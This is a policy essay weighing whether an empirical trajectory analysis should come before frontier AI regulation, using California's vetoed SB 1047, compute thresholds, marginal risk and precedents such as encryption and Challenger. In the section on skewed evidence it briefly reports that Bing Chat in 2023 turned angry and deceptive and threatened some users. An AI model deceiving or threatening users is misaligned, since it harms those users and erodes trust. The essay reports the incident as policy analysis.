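# Should Empirical Analysis of AI's Trajectory Come Before Frontier AI Regulation?

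## Where the demand for an empirical trajectory analysis comes from

On September 29, 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required the developers of the largest artificial intelligence models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) gave several reasons. One that has outlasted the bill was that he would not settle for a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not define the phrase, but in plain terms a trajectory analysis is a study of how AI capabilities have changed, how fast they are changing and where they are likely to go. The demand for one rests on the argument that lawmakers should know where AI capabilities are heading before they impose safety requirements on the companies that build AI systems.

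Those companies build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing text and computer code or answering scientific questions. Laws usually identify frontier models by how much computation was used to train them, by their cost or by the developer's revenue. California's legislators expected such systems to bring advances in medicine, wildfire forecasting and climate science. They also feared that, without proper human control, future systems could help people create biological, chemical and nuclear weapons or attack computer networks.

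### What SB 1047 would have required

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote the bill. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, it passed the state Senate 32 to 1 in May 2024, then the Assembly 48 to 16, and the Senate again 30 to 9 in late August. Between the two Senate votes, Wiener amended it on industry's advice, dropping a proposed Frontier Model Division and the penalty for perjury.

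The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to any model that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, at a cost above $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. It also covered developers who fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on additional data) using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and more than $10 million. An amount of training computation above which a law applies, such as 10²⁶ operations, is called a compute threshold. Because a model had to exceed both the compute and the cost thresholds, the law would no longer have covered new models trained with just over 10²⁶ operations once cheaper computing brought their training cost under $100 million. From 2027, a state agency was to reset the operation counts every year in light of technological developments and the scientific literature. The dollar figures were set in the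 statute and adjusted only for inflation.

The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms". These were mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; the same scale of harm from a model acting with little human oversight in ways that would be crimes if a person did them; and other comparably serious harms. The legislature excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. This exclusion applies a version of what researchers call marginal risk, the risk an AI model adds to what people could already do with existing tools such as search engines.

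Before training a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, build the capability for a full shutdown, and write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for critical harms and when it would shut the model down. It would also have had to follow the protocol and publish a redacted copy. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer would have been barred from releasing the model. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year, and developers would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General.

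The Attorney General could have sued violators for damages and court orders. If a violation caused death, injury, property harm or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the model's training computation for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model at the $100 million threshold, those fines would have been $10 million and $30 million. The state agency's regulations and guidance would have needed approval from a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with seats for the AI industry, the open-source community and experts on weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety.

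Much of the public dispute was about provisions the bill did not contain. Two days before the veto, Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) listed points that opponents had misdescribed, including how confident developers had to be that a model was safe, the scope of the "kill switch" and which developers the bill covered. Developers did not have to prove that a model was safe, only to take reasonable care. The shutdown requirement applied to copies the developer controlled, not to those that others had downloaded and were running themselves.

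*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) distinguishes substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their AI systems, from process rules, which govern how developers go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. Nearly all of SB 1047 consisted of process rules, which required developers to write a protocol, run tests, keep records, hire an auditor and file reports. Its main substantive rule was a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

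### Newsom's three complaints and Wiener's answer

Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He wrote that safety protocols must be adopted, called for proactive guardrails with enforceable consequences, and rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. He was willing for California to act alone if Congress did nothing. But he vetoed a bill whose main requirement was a safety protocol, and he gave three reasons.

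Newsom's first complaint was that size is a poor proxy for danger. Smaller, specialized models might turn out to be as dangerous as large ones or more so, and a law that covered only the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. This complaint has some merit, and it has grown stronger since. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by more than 100 experts, point out that developers can now make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer when it answers, which a threshold based on training computation misses. Casper and his co-authors concede that compute and cost can be bad proxies for risk, but reply that they may be the only workable ones until governments can evaluate AI systems well themselves. Newsom's claim that small models "may emerge" as more dangerous is also a forecast about the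 trajectory of AI, and he offered no trajectory analysis to support it.

Newsom's second complaint was that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He thought it applied stringent standards to even the most basic functions if a large system performed them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, answered that the bill restricted no functions and was about whether a model was safe to release. After release, a developer has little say over what people do with a general-purpose model, and none if it has published the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work. For the harms SB 1047 listed, this answer seems right to me, because rules for settings such as hospitals or banks won't stop someone who wants to use a model to make a weapon. Newsom's approach fits better for a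 faulty medical or lending system, where the setting creates most of the danger.

Of Newsom's three complaints, only the missing empirical basis concerns timing. A legislature could address the other two by changing the threshold or adding a list of high-risk uses, but to address this one it would have to gather evidence first. Newsom did not say what finding would have been enough, or whether he wanted it before every duty in the bill or only before the ban on release.

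Mowshowitz thought Newsom's stated reasons for the veto were a pretext. Newsom had warned of the bill's chilling effect weeks earlier, and in Mowshowitz's view he would have been more likely to veto a version that also covered small developers. That may well be so, but the argument for evidence first has supporters who had nothing to do with the veto, and its merits don't depend on Newsom's motives.

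In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener accused the governor of inconsistency. By his summary, Newsom had found that the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far" and that the risks were urgent but the state must move with caution. Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked a basis in empirical evidence "patently absurd", since leading AI researchers had helped to craft it. He added that the governor's office could have raised its objections while there was still time to amend the bill, and that the companies' voluntary commitments were unenforceable.

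Wiener and Newsom were addressing different questions about evidence. Wiener pointed to the standing of the bill's supporters, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited AI researchers. His office also pointed to a survey in which 73% of AI researchers expressed substantial or extreme concern that AI would fall into the hands of dangerous groups. Expert concern is a kind of evidence, but it does not measure how capabilities are changing, which is what Newsom had asked for.

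Newsom promised to fill the gap, announcing work on a "science-based trajectory analysis of frontier models and their capabilities and attendant risks" (quoted in Axios, *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*, 2024). The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley, would help lead the effort (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*, 2024). Their group released the California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June 2025 (California Governor's Office, 2025).

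### Three things "evidence first" can mean

Newsom applies several standards of evidence in his message without distinguishing them. He wants protection against "demonstrable risks" and praises bills on "specific, known risks", but he also asks for a trajectory analysis and for risk management practices "rooted in science and fact". A lawmaker who tried to satisfy these demands would have to commission different research for each.

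The strictest demand is for proof of past harm. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress relied on it when they wrote to Newsom that there was little scientific evidence of mass-casualty harm from advanced models. The demand is reasonable for scams or fake images, because these harms are frequent and individually limited, so a legislature can count them and then respond. But proof of the critical harms in SB 1047 would come only after a catastrophe, and Newsom had said that California could not wait for one.

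A trajectory analysis in the literal sense would measure a trend towards dangerous capability, which could be done before anyone had been harmed. Researchers would have to specify which ability is dangerous, measure it in successive models, compare it with what people can do without AI, and forecast when it will reach a level that matters. They could make mistakes at any of these steps.

One can also ask that a safeguard be tested and shown to work, because a danger may be real and growing while the proposed remedy does nothing about it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues find only limited evidence that current AI risk management practices work in the real world, partly because there is too little incident reporting and monitoring to judge them. This standard is a problem for people who want to wait before regulating, because much of the missing evidence can come only from developers who already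 use the safeguards and report the results.

Suppose a legislature wants to require watermarks, hidden marks that identify an image as AI-generated, in order to stop fake sexual images of real people. The bill easily passes the test of past harm, since *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), the first edition of the same series, counts such images among the well-established harms. It does badly on the test of a proven safeguard because, according to the same review, moderately sophisticated users can usually get around watermarks. SB 1047 failed the test of past harm because none of its critical harms had occurred, so the case for it had to rest on the trend. An AI bill called "not evidence-based" may have failed any one of these tests, so it helps to ask which.

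### The evidence dilemma

The two International AI Safety Reports call the general problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers can act on thin evidence, which may produce useless or harmful rules, or wait for better evidence, which may come too late. The 2025 edition traces the dilemma to the pace and unpredictability of AI progress. Early measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary, but delay could leave society unprepared or even make it impossible to reduce the harm, for instance if capabilities leap suddenly. The 2026 edition puts more weight on how slowly evidence arrives. The best systems improve noticeably from month to month, major legislation usually takes years, and developers keep much of what they know about their products to themselves. The 2026 edition also warns that early action can entrench measures that do not work, which later evidence will not automatically undo.

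Writing on the 2025 edition finished on December 5, 2024. Before the report came out the next month, OpenAI published early results for a model called o3, which did far better than any earlier model on several of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. Bengio, who chaired the project, added a note saying that o3 had made a breakthrough on a reasoning test he had until recently thought out of reach. He asked readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the risk assessments were written. A careful study by 96 experts had needed a correction within two months. Any trajectory analysis written for a legislature would go out of date in the same way, as would a compute threshold written into a statute.

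At least one large developer, Google DeepMind, accepts both halves of the dilemma. Its safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), grants that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to backfire, but holds that waiting for conclusive evidence is not viable when the potential harms are severe. The plan puts off addressing some risks until more is known about the relevant capabilities, partly on the grounds that AI progress does not usually come in large jumps so long as inputs such as computation grow steadily. Such a jump was Bengio's worst case for waiting. The risk of delay therefore depends partly on the shape of the trajectory. If dangerous abilities grow gradually and someone is measuring them, a legislature can watch for longer than if they arrive at once. To that extent, Newsom was asking for something lawmakers need, though they need it to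 decide whether they can wait at all, as well as what to write if they do.

People who accept all this still take four different positions on what to do. Some would hold back new and far-reaching requirements until research has shown what danger frontier models add beyond existing tools. Others want rules before the evidence is complete, because they think some harms would be too large or too sudden to correct afterwards. Casper and his co-authors argue for laws that produce evidence, starting with process rules such as testing, documentation and incident reporting, and leaving most substantive rules for later. A fourth group supports trigger rules, also called if-then commitments, which are set in advance but apply only once specified evidence appears, such as a test result showing that a model has reached a given level of a dangerous ability.

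## The case for evidence before rules

In September 2024, five days before Newsom's veto, Bommasani, Arora and fifteen colleagues set out the principle behind this position in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard". They warned that major legislation might do more harm than good if lawmakers did not clearly understand the risks it addressed. Newsom soon chose one of them, Fei-Fei Li, to help lead his trajectory analysis.

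The paper does not define "committal", but the term most naturally covers rules that cost a lot to obey, take away people's freedom, or are hard to repeal. On that reading, the more committal a rule is, the more evidence it needs. A duty to publish test results costs a developer fairly little and a legislature can drop it later, so modest evidence is enough. A ban on releasing a class of models denies them to everyone who would have used them, so its supporters need stronger evidence. Courts similarly demand stronger proof to imprison someone than to award damages. Waiting can also be valuable in itself, because it leaves the legislature free to choose later.

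Bommasani and colleagues wanted governments to act in the meantime. They thought the models of 2024 might not be capable of devastating harm, but they expected much more powerful and risky ones in the near future. They therefore asked for early-warning mechanisms "as soon as possible", combining tests for dangerous abilities before release with reports of actual misuse afterwards. They also favored transparency requirements for advanced models, perhaps with a public registry, but wanted more study of which developers to cover and how much they should disclose. Finally, they proposed a blueprint of policy responses to possible conditions, such as a particular capability or a demonstrated harm. With such a blueprint, people who disagree about how likely a large cyberattack is could still agree on what to do if the warning signs appeared.

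The paper sets no stopping point for research. It lists four milestones on the way to the blueprint, including research on the marginal risk of AI in each area, but gives no dates for them. It also does not explain what would count as a high standard of evidence or who would decide that someone had met it. An opponent of any bill could accept the principle and keep asking for more research.

SB 1047's provisions fall at different points on the scale. The duties to test, keep records and report incidents sit near the bottom, while the heaviest fines and the ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk sit much higher. A legislature that followed the principle could have passed the reporting duties and held back the rest, but Newsom had to sign or veto the whole bill.

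### Duties that relied on missing tests

Representative Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, raised a more practical objection in a letter to Wiener on August 7, 2024. She wrote that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). SB 1047 would have made developers assess whether a model could cause a critical harm, but no standardized tests could reliably determine this. The bill also relied on guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. Lofgren said this guidance did not yet exist and objected to basing liability on it.

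With an unreliable test, a developer can release a dangerous model that passed or hold back a safe one that failed. Liability under a vague standard may also stop companies from trying new safeguards. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, wrote in a comment on an *Open Letter* that companies would have to guess what courts would consider reasonable care, and that the safest guess would be "to do exactly what everyone else is doing". In the letter, more than 200 people, many of them startup founders and academics, asked Newsom for a veto. If Chilson is right, the law could freeze safety practice at an early and poor stage, which should worry people who expect a catastrophe as much as those who don't.

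Wiener (2024) answered Lofgren four days later in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*. NIST had just issued detailed draft guidance on the misuse of such models, and the largest developers had already promised the White House and an international meeting in Seoul to run safety tests. The bill referred to outside standards so that its requirements could change as the science did. Wiener wrote that if legislators waited until standards were completely clear, they would "never enact any legislation at all".

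Lofgren was right that there was no settled test and no final guidance. But SB 1047 required reasonable care rather than certainty, and a court can judge care by what was known at the time. Her objection is therefore much stronger against the ban on release, where a developer would have had to act on the result of an unreliable test, than against the duty to run tests and record the results.

Lofgren came close to making that distinction. After Wiener amended the bill, she and Anna Eshoo, another California Democrat in Congress, told the speaker of the State Assembly that there was still no evidence to justify "such a restrictive law at this time" (Lofgren and Eshoo 2024). But they praised the new public reporting requirements, which they thought would make the true risks of frontier models more visible, and they supported the whistleblower protections. To prevent AI-assisted weapons, they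 preferred federal controls on the physical tools needed to make them. They argued that a state ban would do little because Californians could download the same model if someone published it in another state.

Lofgren also complained that the bill neglected demonstrable harms such as discrimination and nonconsensual deepfakes. Wiener replied that California's legislature addresses such problems in separate bills, and that about 30 AI bills were still pending. Newsom later signed 17 of that session's AI bills, according to a lawyer quoted in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill*. So the state did legislate on harms for which it had evidence, and the dispute was about whether it should also legislate on harms with less evidence.

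### Dangerous compared with what?

Bommasani and colleagues recommended research on marginal risk, and Martin Casado, a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, made such research a condition for new law. *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (Casado, 2024) argued that lawmakers should depart from existing regulation only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems". Governments have policed computers for decades, and the laws they developed already apply to AI. If lawmakers add rules without knowing what AI has changed, they may burden developers while attackers keep using the tools they already have.

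He supported this with two false alarms. Many people had called OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 too dangerous to release, but far more powerful models had since been in use for years with what he called "minimal effects on the threat landscape". Others had predicted that deepfakes would skew the 2024 presidential election, but he had not seen one meaningful example. These cases are good reasons to distrust warnings based only on intuition. They don't show that the next models will be harmless, because the fear behind SB 1047 was about abilities that earlier models lacked.

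Casado also uses "marginal risk" in an unusually narrow sense, to mean a new class of risk that requires "a paradigmatic shift in policy". His example is the internet worm, a program that spreads by itself from computer to computer. If a model let ten times as many people carry out a familiar kind of cyberattack, that would be a large marginal risk on the usual definition, but it might not count on Casado's because the attack is not new. So anyone who asks for proof of marginal risk before regulating should say which definition they mean.

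Someone also has to produce the evidence. Casado cited leading academics in support of his approach, but Bommasani and colleagues had coupled the study of marginal risk with transparency requirements, partly because outsiders cannot analyze risks without information from developers. Casado did not ask for such requirements. Lawmakers could wait indefinitely if they hold out for research that is impossible without the companies' data but let the companies withhold it. This is one reason critics say that calls for evidence serve to delay regulation.

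Casado has kept to this view. In the a16z podcast episode *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, he and two colleagues argue that governments should regulate harmful uses of AI rather than its development until they better understand the marginal risks. NetChoice (2024), a technology trade association, and seven other groups had urged the same approach on Newsom, calling the harms in SB 1047 "entirely theoretical". Punishing misuse works well for fraud, where most offenders want to stay out of prison and courts can order them to repay the victims. It offers much less protection against attackers who are willing to die, or against attacks that kill thousands of people before any trial.

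### Probabilities of catastrophe and policies that don't need them

Supporters of early rules often cite estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and one of the seventeen authors, and Sayash Kapoor, then a doctoral student there, attacked these numbers in July 2024 in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. A forecaster, they argued, has three ways to justify a probability to a skeptic:

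- **Past cases.** Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from records of similar drivers, but nothing resembling extinction by AI has ever happened.
- **A reliable model.** Astronomers can work out the risk from large asteroids because they know how the frequency of impacts falls as size increases. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and how governments will respond to it.
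- **Personal judgment.** This is all that remains, and the judgments differ enormously.

Their example was a 2022 forecasting tournament. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and the experts' median was 3%. Among forecasters with strong track records, the median was 0.38%, and a quarter gave a figure close to zero. The participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

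Track records cannot settle who is right about rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet under a standard scoring rule, it would take on the order of 100 million forecasts to show with 95% confidence that the other forecaster was better.

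This is a strong argument against basing a law on anyone's probability of extinction, but SB 1047 didn't depend on one. The critical harms it covered could fall far short of extinction, and Wiener had told Lofgren that existential risk was not its focus. The same uncertainty also applies to claims about the effects of restricting AI. Narayanan and Kapoor claimed that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and a reader objected in the comments that they could not be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk. They answer that the burden of proof falls on people who want the state to restrict freedom. That is a principle about legitimate government, which more research on AI will not confirm or refute.

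They do accept forecasts of AI milestones, such as economic effects or scores on ability tests, because these events recur and forecasters can build a track record. Newsom's trajectory analysis would consist largely of such forecasts, so their argument does not undermine it. They caution, though, that high test scores are often a poor guide to what AI will do in the world.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect experts to go on disagreeing about AI risk, so they recommend policies that "remain helpful, or at least not harmful" if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. These include early-warning systems, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. They also include better defenses against biological attack, such as restricting access to dangerous materials, which work whether the attacker learned from a chatbot or a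 textbook. Narayanan and Kapoor reject most of what they call nonproliferation, which limits who can obtain powerful AI, for example through licenses or bans on models with published weights. They argue that the knowledge needed to build such models is already widespread, and that a society that relies on keeping AI scarce will be badly exposed once someone leaks or copies it.

Some people who expect far more from AI agree with part of this. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) reports that Kapoor and the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes humans within a few years, substantially agree on near-term policy priorities.

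The journalist Derek Thompson made the sharpest recent challenge to Narayanan and Kapoor in *Is artificial intelligence normal?* (2026). He accepted much of what they say about jobs but not their view of the dangers. He argued that AI differs from earlier technologies because even its developers don't know what abilities will emerge, and that this could justify government limits on what companies may release. Narayanan and Kapoor replied the same month in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They wrote that an intervention needs a stronger case the more it rests on anticipated harm, restricts people not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. SB 1047 would have had the first two features but not the third.

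Their position has softened on some points. In 2025 they listed export controls on hardware among the nonproliferation policies they opposed, but in 2026 they called American chip controls "a modest intervention" on which reasonable people can disagree. In 2025 they also stressed that automated searches for software flaws tend to favor defenders. They still think defenders have the advantage in the long run, but they now warn that AI could upset the balance for a time and that schools, hospitals and power grids "will be at real risk".

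In *At a glance*, a list of their essays, Narayanan and Kapoor summarize one from 2025 as claiming that no capability threshold "will lead to sudden impacts". If that held for every kind of harm, legislatures would have time to watch and learn, but it may not hold for attacks. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change because companies take years to reorganize around a new technology, and they concede that attackers don't have to.

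Their main argument against restrictions is that openly available models trail the best ones by only a few months, so restrictions would delay the spread of a dangerous ability only briefly. This supports their call for better defenses, but it also weakens the case for waiting, because a legislature that waited until a frontier model had shown the ability would have only those few months to act. They also admit that governments have so far done little to build those defenses.

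### Compute thresholds as a test of early rules

Critics of early regulation say it tends to aim at the wrong target. Compute thresholds are a good test of this claim because lawmakers set them with little evidence. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, and SB 1047 both used 10²⁶. Bommasani and colleagues saw "no solid evidence behind these numbers". The researcher Sara Hooker went further in 2024, calling the link between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026).

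Thresholds rest on scaling laws, the finding that a model's errors fall predictably as developers spend more computation on training it. In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI announced o1, a model that did better on hard problems the longer it was allowed to compute before answering. Computation at the time of use is called inference. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offered a rule of thumb for how far it can replace training, counting in orders of magnitude (factors of ten):

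effective training compute = actual training compute + 0.7 × extra inference

With 10,000 times the usual inference, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of SB 1047's threshold, performs roughly like one trained with 10²⁷ operations, because four extra orders of magnitude of inference are equivalent to 2.8 of training. By the same rule, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations would need about 27 times the usual inference to perform like one trained at the threshold. In the studies behind the rule, each extra order of magnitude of inference is equivalent to between 0.5 and 1 order of magnitude of training, so the multiple could be anywhere from 10 to 100.

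These are rough estimates. Ord notes that many methods stop improving after a certain amount of inference, and that the gains are largest where a model can check its answers, as in mathematics and programming. Some hacking tasks can also be checked, because an attempt to break into a system either works or fails, so the threshold may work least well against one of the harms SB 1047 was meant to prevent.

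Developers can also get around a threshold by training a small model on the outputs of a large one, or by building on existing models. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) concludes that training compute does not determine capability at the frontier, and finds that the European, British and former American federal thresholds all leave out inference. A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects 165 models above the European threshold and 81 above 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2028. SB 1047's additional cost threshold would have limited that growth, but NetChoice objected that an "average market price" for cloud computing would be hard to determine because large customers negotiate their own prices.

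Defenders of thresholds reply that no better measure was available. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) grant that compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. But developers can estimate it before training starts, it is cheap to calculate, and cloud providers can verify it without seeing a company's secrets. Tests of dangerous abilities track risk better, but they are harder to carry out and come later, and nobody can count a model's users before its release. Heim and Koessler therefore want to use compute only as an initial filter to select models for examination, and to base the required safeguards on the results. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) likewise calls thresholds a "simple and clean, albeit imprecise" solution.

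Heim and Koessler thought that the link between compute and risk might weaken gradually, but o1 appeared four months after they published. The critics were right that the measure was fragile and that a threshold written into law would soon go out of date. Waiting would not necessarily have produced a better threshold, however. Two years later, Ansari still calls training thresholds "necessary" as a first screen, though "not sufficient". Ord considered counting inference compute too, but a threshold would then depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself, which is harder to regulate.

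Newsom's preferred target for regulation, systems used in high-risk settings, has a similar flaw. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that labeling whole fields such as insurance or hiring "high-risk" may be a mistake, since a single field can include both automated decisions about people and document scanning.

The harm done by a poorly chosen target depends on what the law requires of the models it covers. If a threshold only decides who must file a report, the government loses some information about the models it misses and receives some useless reports about harmless ones. If a threshold decides who needs permission to release a model, it can block useful products while a more dangerous one is released without it. The history of compute thresholds therefore supports both the sliding scale and letting an agency update the numbers, as SB 1047 would have done.

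### Encryption as a precedent

Kapoor and Narayanan cite encryption, the scrambling of messages so that only the intended recipient can read them, as a case in which early restrictions did harm. The American government feared that encryption would help criminals hide from the police, so it put export controls on encryption software, proposed that products include a back door for investigators, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive decisions eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Casado also counts back doors in cryptography among the policies that failed every time governments tried them.

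The story supports gathering evidence first in one respect, because officials acted on a harm they expected and underrated a benefit that nobody could yet measure. But Kapoor and Narayanan do not estimate how much harm the controls did, and the government reversed them, which weakens the fear that early rules are permanent. The stakes also differed, since officials worried that encryption would conceal crimes, whereas SB 1047 was about models that might help someone commit a mass killing.

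As a counterexample, Kapoor and Narayanan mention that Americans accepted a large expansion of federal surveillance after the invention of dynamite led to widespread terrorism. Controls on nuclear weapons were also very costly, but the two consider them at least partly enforceable because a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They see no such bottleneck for AI, whose basic techniques are well known, so they expect controls on it to fail as controls on encryption did. Better evidence that AI is dangerous would not answer this argument, which is about whether restrictions can work.

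## The case for rules before the evidence is complete

Officials who restricted encryption acted on a fear and did harm. Supporters of early AI rules point to the opposite mistake, when governments waited for proof that tobacco and fossil fuels were harmful even though the companies selling them already had it. Casper and colleagues made this argument at length in February 2025. They support using evidence, but object to a standard so high that lawmakers wait for findings that companies and researchers are currently unlikely to produce.

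Proof of a catastrophe can come only after one, as Transformer, a publication about AI policy, also noted. A rule meant to prevent the first catastrophe therefore has to rest on other evidence, such as theory, laboratory tests or experience with other technologies. Newsom's own advisers came to agree. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) states that evidence-based policymaking is "not limited to data and observations of realized harms". Its example is a nuclear weapon, which people know is destructive without seeing one explode. The example makes the case for AI rules look stronger than it is, because physicists could calculate the force of a bomb from well-tested theory, and no theory of that quality predicts what the next AI model will be able to do. But it does show that a danger can be established without proof of past harm.

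### Why the evidence may be skewed

AI companies largely decide for themselves what the public learns about their systems. In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, an AI assistant for browsing the web. It was usually helpful, but with some users it became angry and deceptive, and it sometimes threatened them. Nobody was hurt, because the program could only produce text. Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing an account of what had gone wrong. Casper and colleagues think such an account would have helped other researchers a great deal. They add that developers commonly published the code and methods behind their best systems before 2020 but have since become much more selective.

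Researchers also tend to study what they can measure. Insults to a demographic group are easy to spot, so developers can fairly easily train a model not to produce them. The same model may still describe people from that group in subtly different terms, which takes much more work to detect. Casper and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found many benchmarks (standard tests) for harmlessness mostly reflected a model's general capability. A developer could therefore build a more capable model and report it as progress on safety. In the machine learning conference version of their paper, Casper and colleagues accuse some industry papers of such "safety washing". Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, compares benchmarks to experiments on laboratory mice, which often behave differently from mice in the wild.

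Researchers themselves are another source of skew. Most are white or Asian men who work in English, in a handful of countries, and they have generally benefited from new technology. They may not think to test for caste discrimination in India, for example. Other researchers examined 100 influential machine learning papers from 2008 to 2019 and found an overwhelming emphasis on performance. By Hiscott's account, only 2% mentioned any negative potential.

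Many researchers also work for the companies that regulation would affect, or have received funding from them. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the top 20 organizations by number of papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading AI conference. Hiscott cites a 2020 study of a few prestigious universities, in which 88% of the AI faculty and 97% of the ethics faculty had at some point worked for a large technology company or received funding from one.

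These points are not equally strong. The faculty figures count anyone who ever took a grant or a job, which is common in computer science, and they don't show that the money changed anybody's findings. The researchers' backgrounds better explain why they might overlook caste than why they would overlook a biological weapon. Some biases may also run the other way, because researchers who try and fail to get a model to do something alarming often have no paper to publish. Selective disclosure is the most serious problem because outsiders cannot study an incident that the company never describes, whatever anyone's motives or background.

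### What nine safe flights can show

Even an honest and complete record contains little information about harms without precedent. Casper and colleagues use the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Challenger had flown nine times without an accident, and they write that this record was one reason engineers neglected safety warnings.

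A short record of success can rule out only very large risks. If every flight has the same independent chance *p* of disaster, the chance of nine safe flights in a row is (1 − *p*)⁹. Challenger itself had flown nine times and the whole shuttle fleet 24 times, so the table covers both.

| True risk per flight | Chance of 9 safe flights | Chance of 24 safe flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 8% | 0.1% |
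| 1 in 10 | 39% | 8% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 79% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 98% |

Statisticians commonly rule out a level of risk if the observed record would have had less than a 5% chance of happening at that level. By that standard, nine safe flights rule out only risks above 28% per flight, and 24 safe flights rule out only those above 12%. It would take about 300 safe flights to rule out a risk of 1 in 100, and about 3,000 to rule out 1 in 1,000. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 missions, or about one in every 68. At that rate, a shuttle had an 87% chance of completing nine flights safely, so Challenger's record was weak evidence that it was safe.

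The calculation also assumes that all flights are alike, but Challenger's last launch was on an unusually cold morning, and the cold stiffened the rubber seals in the booster rockets. Engineers at the company that built the boosters had seen damaged seals after earlier flights, and the evening before the launch they argued against it, but managers overruled them. Their knowledge of the seals was a far better guide to the risk than the count of safe landings, and few people outside the program had access to it.

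Casado argues from the harmless record of GPT-2 and its successors. People have used language models so often that, for the models already released, the kind of disaster SB 1047 was written to prevent must be very rare per use. The record is much weaker evidence about a more capable successor, just as a rocket's safe flights are weaker evidence about a new design. Testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, or investigating a near miss, can reveal hazards that a record of safe use doesn't show.

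The statistics alone don't support regulation, however. A record too short to rule out a 1 in 10 risk does not make that risk likely, and the same is true of any new technology. Supporters of a rule still need a positive reason to expect harm, as the booster engineers had.

### Tobacco, fossil fuels and the ozone layer

Studies in the 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer, and in 1954 the American Cancer Society found that smokers had a 52% higher death rate. According to the California report by Bommasani and colleagues, the tobacco companies' own research confirmed the danger. Yet one executive explained that "doubt is our product", and in public the companies paid for statements that stressed uncertainty and supported organizations that called for more studies, so that a well-supported finding looked controversial.

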